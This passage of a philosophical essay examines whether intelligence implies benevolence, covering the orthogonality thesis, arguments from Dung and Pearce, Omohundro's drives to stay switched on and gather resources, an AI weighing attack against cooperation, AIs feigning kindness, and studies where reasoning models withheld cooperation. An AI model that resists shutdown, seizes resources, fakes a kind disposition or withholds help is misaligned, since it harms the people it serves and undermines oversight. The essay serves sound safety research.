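The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended Hume's view of people to all possible minds. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

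He says "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis would follow easily if Hume were right that no belief can motivate an agent by itself. Bostrom gives three ways it could be true even if Hume were wrong.

- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs.
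- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them.
- It might work so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

Bostrom doesn't claim that every goal is equally sensible. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner.

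#### Possible, but how likely?

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't conflict with a correlation between intelligence and good behaviour. The word "orthogonal" may mislead, because statisticians often use it to mean uncorrelated. Tall people weigh more on average, even though some tall people are lighter than some short people. Similarly, the thesis could be true even if 99 out of every 100 highly intelligent minds were kind.

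The lower rate of violent convictions among high-scoring Swedish men is therefore not evidence against Bostrom's thesis. The thesis rules out inferring that a mind must be good because it is very intelligent. Fox and Shulman (2010) reject the same inference for AI in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*. But the thesis is not evidence that the correlation is an illusion, or that the next highly intelligent mind will be cruel. To judge how likely that is, we would need to know how the mind came to have its goals.

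Bostrom also gives a reason to think that an intelligent mind would usually keep its final goals: if its future self wants something else, it will probably get less of what it wants now. But he allows some exceptions, such as a mind that needs others to trust it and whose goals they can inspect. Such a mind might make itself value keeping promises for its own sake, because nobody would deal with it otherwise. Cleverness could then produce something close to real honesty, but like the peace between raiding bands, this depends on having partners worth dealing with.

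### Would a mind obey the moral truths it discovered?

The best-known argument that a highly intelligent mind must be good combines several positions from moral philosophy. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung defends Bostrom's thesis and discusses Olle Häggström's version of this argument. That version runs as follows, with its assumption about the strength of moral motives spelled out.

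1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover these truths.
3. A mind that sincerely judges that it ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. That motive is stronger than all its other motives.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent mind will do what is right.

The conclusion needs all four premises.

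| If this is false | A highly intelligent mind might |
|---|---|
| Moral realism | Reason perfectly and still reach moral views opposite to ours, because there is no independent truth to find |
| The mind finds the truths | Follow a false moral theory with complete confidence |
| Moral internalism | Know that killing is wrong and have no motive to avoid it |
| The moral motive is strongest | Feel reluctant to kill and do it anyway |

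The fourth case is common among humans. It is Aristotle's weak-willed man, and also Roscoe's warrior, who overcomes an aversion to killing.

Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that the mind will do what is right, not that it will be kind. If the moral truth were that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, a mind that acted on it could be very harsh. To conclude that the mind would be benevolent, we would also have to know that morality requires benevolence.

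#### How many philosophers accept the premises?

Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of morality, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were almost evenly divided on whether someone can sincerely judge an act right without any motive to do it, with 45% favouring the view that this is possible (externalism) and 41% the view that it is not (internalism).

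If the two answers were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would accept both realism and internalism (0.65 × 0.41). The true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

Hume's argument helps explain why moral realism and internalism are awkward to combine. If beliefs about facts never move us by themselves, but moral judgements always do, then moral judgements aren't beliefs about facts. A realist who is also an internalist has to reject Hume's claim about beliefs. That is a respectable position, but anyone who argues that understanding what is right must make a mind good has to defend it.

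Many internalists hold a weaker version, in which a moral judgement motivates people only if they are psychologically normal or practically rational. Someone with severe depression may sincerely believe that he ought to visit a sick friend and feel no motivation to do it. A mind very unlike ours might not meet the condition either.

#### Dung's reply

Dung grants the strong version of internalism for the sake of argument but thinks the conclusion still doesn't follow. Internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what will happen to a mind that learns a lot of ethics.

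He illustrates this with the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well but is unmoved by it. She might be a professor of ethics who gives her students excellent advice and never feels any need to follow it. Strong internalists usually allow that such a person could exist, but they deny that she is really making moral judgements when she says "I ought to". Perhaps she only means that other people would say she ought to.

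According to internalism, a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips never sincerely judged that killing was wrong, but it would still have killed everyone.

A realist could reply that this machine doesn't know everything. If truly understanding a moral truth includes being moved by it, then a mind that isn't moved lacks some knowledge, and is less intelligent than we supposed. But the machine can lack that knowledge and still plan, invent and kill better than anyone else. Counting moral insight as part of intelligence would only make "intelligent minds are good" true by definition. I think Dung has the better argument, at least for anyone worried about what such a mind would do.

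#### Do moral insight and intelligence grow together?

The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung also discusses, raises a more cautious objection. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, a mind with high general intelligence would usually respond to moral considerations too, and it would be hard to remove that ability without damaging its others. This is a claim about what usually happens, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

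In a short summary of his paper, Dung mentions some historical evidence for such a link and credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for it. Very few of the great scientists of the time supported the Nazis, and most of the leading researchers in Germany and Austria soon left. But many of those who left, including Albert Einstein, were Jewish and had strong reasons to leave regardless of their moral insight. Two German winners of the Nobel Prize in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

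Dung's main reply is that being good at moral reasoning doesn't give a mind moral aims. He compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win. Losing that desire would be bad by the standard of the footballer's present aim, because he might then join the other side. A mind that wants only paperclips could likewise understand why it should want something else but have no motive to change.

However, people do sometimes change their deepest aims. Dung answers that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. He also answers that humans may differ from machines in this respect. That protects his conclusion about AI, but intelligence and goals could still be connected in humans. The restraint view requires only that connection to explain the difference between people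 and chimpanzees.

Dung finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them for results their designers choose. Training makes a system better at getting the reward, whatever the designers have chosen. Some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by skillfully going round in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether any reward at all could produce a mind with broad abilities, and whether the point holds for systems trained in other ways.

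### Pearce on feeling the pain of others

The philosopher David Pearce thinks the thesis relies on too narrow an idea of intelligence. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he accepts that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests, know that their victims suffer and don't care. But he thinks their understanding of that suffering is shallow.

1. An intelligent mind represents the world accurately, and a more intelligent one represents more of it.
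2. How pain feels to the person who has it is part of the world.
3. To represent that feeling fully is to feel it as one's own.
4. A mind that felt everyone's pain as its own could not wantonly hurt anyone.
5. So a mind that understood everything, including every point of view, would be benevolent.

His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone being touched feel the touch on their own bodies. He sees callousness as a gap in a person's knowledge. In his view, evolution left all of us with the illusion that the world centres on ourselves, which makes ordinary people "quasi-sociopaths" by the standards of a mind with fuller knowledge.

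Pearce accepts that an unconscious machine could be very powerful without knowing what suffering is, so his argument doesn't cover every mind that might be dangerous. He also doesn't expect the benevolent mind to be especially fond of humans. He doubts it would want meat-eating "killer apes" to go on living in their present form, and imagines that it might turn a person's matter into a blissful angel.

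G Gordon Worley III, commenting under the essay, objects to the third step. We may understand other people with the same machinery we use to understand ourselves, which may be why their pain can hurt us. A different kind of mind could use separate machinery to model others, and it would then have no reason to feel empathy. A doctor can predict how much a kidney stone will hurt, and what the patient will say and do, without feeling pain herself.

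Another commenter replies that a mind isn't "full-spectrum" unless it understands every subjective point of view at least as well as we do. This has some force, because a doctor who has never had a kidney stone probably lacks some knowledge of what it is like. But knowing what a pain is like isn't the same as being in pain. A woman who has had a kidney stone can remember what it was like while feeling fine. A torturer who was once tortured himself may know exactly what his victim feels and use that knowledge to choose his methods.

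The fourth step also has problems. People often accept pain to get something they want more, as marathon runners do, so a mind that shared its victims' pain might still hurt them to get what it wanted. It might also find a way to switch the feeling off, or end the pain by killing the victims quickly.

If a mind spared people only because their pain hurt it, its motive would be self-interest. Its restraint might be very reliable, but it would not be benevolence. Pearce could answer that a mind free of the illusion of being a separate self would no longer distinguish its own good from anyone else's. Accurate knowledge of how others feel would not be enough for that, because someone can know exactly how another person's toothache feels and still care more about his own. The mind would also have to stop caring especially about itself.

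## Whether the pattern extends to minds more intelligent than humans

Hall argues that people became better by becoming smarter, and that machines will do the same. This extrapolates the pattern beyond the range of intelligence in which anyone has observed it. Even if more intelligent people were always gentler, a mind far more intelligent than any person might not be.

The Swedish conscripts show how badly an extrapolation can go. In the general comparison, scoring two points higher lowered a man's risk of a violent conviction from 6.6% to 3.0%. Nothing in the formula stops us from trying a mind that scores 20 points higher, which is equivalent to 150 IQ points:

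−1.506 − (20 × 0.19) = −5.306, a risk of about one in 18 million

The Swedish result offers limited reassurance about minds more intelligent than humans, because the test scale had only nine points and everyone who took it was a young man whom a court could send to prison. In Finland, offending fell as scores rose but levelled off among the men with the highest scores.

Two commenters on an online forum disagreed about how much this kind of evidence should count. One thought there were good philosophical reasons to accept the orthogonality thesis for AI, but that its supporters had neglected evidence from criminology that people with higher IQs commit less crime and violence. The other replied that anyone who wrote out and defended the extrapolation would soon notice its flaws, and compared it to rockets: big ones blow up less often than small ones, but nobody would therefore trust a rocket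 a hundred times bigger than any before it. The first commenter answered that big rockets are safer because their builders spend more on testing, and that no similar explanation seems to apply to intelligent people. The commenter added that if the thesis is true of AI, someone should explain why it appears to be false of humans.

The thesis is compatible with such a correlation, so the correlation doesn't make it false of humans. But the first commenter was right to ask for an explanation, because how far the pattern extends depends on its cause. If clever people commit fewer crimes because they have good jobs to lose, we can't infer anything from that about a machine with no job. The pattern might extend much further if the reason is that they understand their victims better and so care about them.

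### Three routes from intelligence to good conduct

In 2010, Fox and Shulman considered three ways in which greater intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well. The AI might find that good behaviour serves its other goals, have a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each route is insufficient or unlikely to work unless people deliberately design the AI for it and the right conditions hold.

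#### Good behaviour pays

People often cooperate because others can reward or punish them. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, which Fox helped write, gives the examples of returned favours, a good reputation and society's penalties for misbehaviour. It argues that such incentives give an AI a reason to treat people well only while it and they have roughly equal power.

The earlier model of two raiding bands shows why. Each band got 3 a year from peace, 5 from a surprise raid, and 1 a year once both were raiding. Suppose that one band becomes much stronger, so that it gets *r* a year while they raid each other. The less harm its neighbours can do, the higher *r* is. Peace now pays the stronger band only if

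*d* ≥ 2 ÷ (5 − *r*)

where *d* is still the weight it gives to next year's gain. If *r* is 1, the bands are equal and *d* must be at least 0.5. If *r* is 2, *d* must be at least 0.67, and if *r* is 2.5, at least 0.8. Once *r* rises above 3, raiding pays better than peace every year, and no amount of patience will stop the stronger band. The same foresight that kept the peace between equals now recommends war.

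In a talk on the paper, Fox used people's treatment of horses as an example, according to Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). Horses can't punish people who treat them badly, but Cannon objects that the animal rights movement has grown anyway. That movement, like the laws that protect animals, is evidence of kindness, so it doesn't support the argument that behaving well is in one's own interest.

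Unequal parties can also cooperate because each has something the other wants. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* calls this mutualism and points out that it often occurs between groups that pose no threat to each other. Such an arrangement may end when the stronger side finds a better supplier. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in about 1915, but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them.

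The outlook is better if an AI is strong but can't be sure of winning. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that such an AI would have less motive to attack than people often assume when they imagine an all-powerful one. It would weigh what it could gain by cooperating against what it would get if an attack succeeded or failed.

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0, and cooperation 60. The AI would attack only if its chance of success was above 60%. If people could satisfy most of its wants with few resources, so that cooperation was worth 95, it would need a chance above 95%. Shulman therefore suggests building AIs whose demands can be met with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between the value of cooperation and that of a successful attack. This wouldn't restrain an AI that was certain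 to win, because 100 is still more than 95.

#### A lasting disposition to be kind

People don't work out the costs and benefits every time they are kind. Someone who grew up among neighbours who rewarded kindness may still be kind in a strange city where nobody will find out. Being truly kind also helps people win trust, because a pretence is hard to keep up for years. An AI that depended on people's trust for a time might likewise become kind and stay kind after it became powerful.

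For this to work, people would have to be able to tell a kind disposition from an imitation, and the AI would have to keep the disposition when it no longer needed it. Greater intelligence could make both harder, because a cleverer mind is better at pretending and may also be able to rewrite its own character, which people mostly can't do. But people might be able to inspect an AI's workings directly, which would help them detect a pretence.

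Human mildness may also have a history that an AI would lack, if Wrangham is right that it comes from generations of executions.

#### Valuing people for their own sake

LessWrong describes a change, which it attributes to Kant, in which people who value kindness as a means to an end come to value it for itself. It calls this unlikely in a very powerful AI, for the same reason that Bostrom expects intelligent minds to keep their final goals. Cannon replies that people and even existing computer programs have competing goals and act on different ones in different situations. He doubts that a mind too inflexible to do this would be superintelligent. He may be right that a highly intelligent mind would change, but the change could just as easily be for the worse.

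Fox also argued in the talk that most complicated goals are incompatible with human life, because people could survive in very few of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms. This is weak evidence about what a real AI would want, because nobody picks an AI's goals at random from all the possible ones. But it is a good reason to doubt that a goal chosen without considering people would happen to suit them.

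Cannon agrees with Fox that people should engineer benevolence into AI rather than wait for it to appear. But he is more hopeful, because he doubts that a civilisation can survive long enough to become vastly more powerful without also becoming more benevolent. That seems plausible for rivals who could destroy each other, but a civilisation could learn restraint towards such rivals and still treat the powerless as people treat chickens.

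In another online discussion, one participant gave Jane Goodall as an example of a highly capable mind that came to care about a less intelligent species. Another replied that leading mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists, and that most people, including very intelligent ones, care little about the rights of chimpanzees. Goodall's work shows that such concern is possible, but in most people it is evidently too weak to protect chimpanzees, which are endangered mainly because people hunt them, clear their forests and spread disease.

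### Does the urge to dominate come from evolution?

An AI that doesn't care about people might still leave them alone. In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. In their view, people connect intelligence with dominance because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain rank and have more offspring. They add that AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people give them.

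Zador and LeCun point out that female Asian elephants live in close groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. If the two sexes are about equally intelligent, intelligence can't explain the difference. The same reasoning made bonobos and chimpanzees a useful comparison, and it supports the claim that intelligence alone doesn't make an animal seek power.

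#### Selection by breeders

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems are subject to natural selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich describe his argument and reply to it in *The Selfish Machine?*. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that they pass on their differences, and that some of these differences affect how many descendants they leave. AI systems differ from each other, new versions inherit features from old ones, and companies abandon the versions that do badly. Hendrycks expects AIs to become selfish because natural selection tends to favour selfishness.

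Boudry and Friederich answer that domestic animals also meet these conditions. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and they have mostly chosen friendly ones. Developers have even more control than breeders, because they can copy an improvement from a rival's system or redesign their own from scratch. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) adds that fierce competition between companies needn't make their products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety.

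However, customers may never notice that an AI is deceiving them, whereas passengers hear about plane crashes. Belyaev selected foxes by how they reacted to a gloved hand. If some foxes had been clever enough to recognise the test, he might have bred those that were best at seeming tame. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AIs could become very dangerous if they "went feral", meaning they reproduced and competed without human control.

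#### Conflict without an urge to dominate

An AI might come into conflict with people even if it had no urge to dominate them. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully unless carefully designed. A machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so an advanced AI would tend to seek both.

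Bostrom's machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, for example, would have a reason to stop tourists from carrying sand away on their feet, and to stop anyone who tried to switch it off, even if it had no wish to rule anyone. The Ngogo chimpanzees benefited from their neighbours' land, and a machine with a use for the same land would have a reason to take it even if it had not inherited any hostility to strangers.

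In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that people use "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that persist in every situation and a deep impulse to preserve themselves. Programmed systems have narrow targets that depend on the context, and they do nothing when nobody is asking them for anything. This description fits a chatbot waiting for a question better than a system in the middle of a long task, because that system can't finish the task if someone switches it off. Not having evolved removes one likely cause of conflict, but others may appear as people give AI systems longer and more open-ended tasks.

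### Experiments on language models

Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers can put models of different ability in the same situation and see which ones cooperate. They can also compare ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer.

#### Games in which cooperation is costly

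Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested language models with a four-player public goods game. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of his own 100 points, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200. They ran this game 100 times with each model, and a single-round prisoner's dilemma another 100 times.

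| Models, without and with reasoning | Public goods: cooperated without reasoning | Public goods: cooperated with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated without reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 | 95 | 16 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
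| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | 93 | 100 | 96 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every case, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude with reasoning also cooperated far more than DeepSeek's V3 without it, so reasoning wasn't the only factor.

The Spanish students who reasoned better also cooperated less in single games, but people and models differed when the games were repeated. More intelligent people learned that cooperation benefited them, while groups of four o1 models cooperated only about 20% of the time over ten rounds. Those groups earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o models. The researchers did not tell the models how many rounds there would be, but showed them the result of each round before the next.

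In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on, and groups with more o1 models earned less in total.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a similar game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute, and could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

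In one set of results, however, more reasoning went with more generosity. The researchers ran the reasoning model o3-mini at three levels of reasoning, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 11.1 and then 12.6 at the highest, though results at the highest level varied widely. Copies of the model at that level earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. They probably lost much of the benefit of contributing by punishing each other.

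#### When helping costs nothing

A model that keeps its points may just be trying to win. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that motive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model had 20 rounds to complete tasks, each requiring four pieces of information that other copies might hold. A copy could send information without losing it or paying anything, and the instructions told all ten to cooperate and maximise the total revenue.

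OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked for and shared what was needed. The less capable o3-mini reached 50%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 79%. Across eight models, the correlation between capability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8, so a strong link in either direction is possible. Yadav and colleagues measured capability by people's votes on which model gave the better answer, which is only a rough guide to intelligence.

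To find out whether the models were unable or unwilling to help, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered all requests, o3 reached 95%, so it could handle the rest of the job. When the program made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached only 15%. They conclude that o3 was withholding information, and a study of the models' written reasoning supports this. A small bonus for sharing greatly improved cooperation among the models that withheld.

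The result for o3-mini is harder to explain, because its performance fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests for it, which should have made the work easier. The automatic requests may have confused the model, in which case some of what looks like unwillingness was incompetence.

#### What training explains

These experiments are good evidence that greater capability doesn't guarantee cooperation, even when a model gives up nothing by cooperating. They don't show that intelligence itself makes a mind selfish, because the models differ in their training as well as their ability. Li and Shirado suggest, as a possible explanation, that companies use human feedback to train models to respond generously, while some reasoning techniques go back to programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

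Training also complicates the evidence that more capable AI behaves better. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett note that the more capable models now in use tend to agree more with people's moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to expensive safety training, and say that capable models without it don't show the same agreement. Similarly, big rockets are safe because their builders spend more on testing them.

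Changing how much a single model reasons is a fairer test, since its training stays the same. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of public goods games when it answered at once, but in 33% when Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first. In one trial with five steps, GPT-4o's last step included ensuring its own self-interest, although the researchers had not told it to earn as many points as possible. The o3-mini results suggest that more reasoning can make another model cooperate more.

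All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The games also gave every player the same powers, so they can't show how an AI would treat people who could no longer reward or punish it.

### What people expect

Many people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. Myers and Everett tested this in nine studies with 3,895 participants. In several of the studies, people read about an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the AI or the man to be. When the description said only that the AI or the man was highly intelligent, people also expected better morals.

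People might have meant only that an intelligent machine would understand moral rules better, which is reasonable. To check this, the researchers defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and asked separately about moral understanding and moral motivation. People expected a sudden increase in intelligence to improve both. The expected rise in OmegaAI's motivation to be fair, help others and avoid harm was about one standard deviation, roughly twice the expected rise for Tom.

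Myers and Everett point out that people who expect more intelligent AI to behave better may be roughly right about today's models, but for the wrong reason. If capable models behave well because of safety training, these people could be badly mistaken about a capable model whose makers skipped that training.

In one study, however, participants thought a large increase in OmegaAI's intelligence made it more moral and more trustworthy, but no less dangerous. Their views of Tom resembled the argument about the stranger at night. They considered him less dangerous if he was highly intelligent than if he was not, but more dangerous after he took a pill that suddenly gave him superhuman intelligence.
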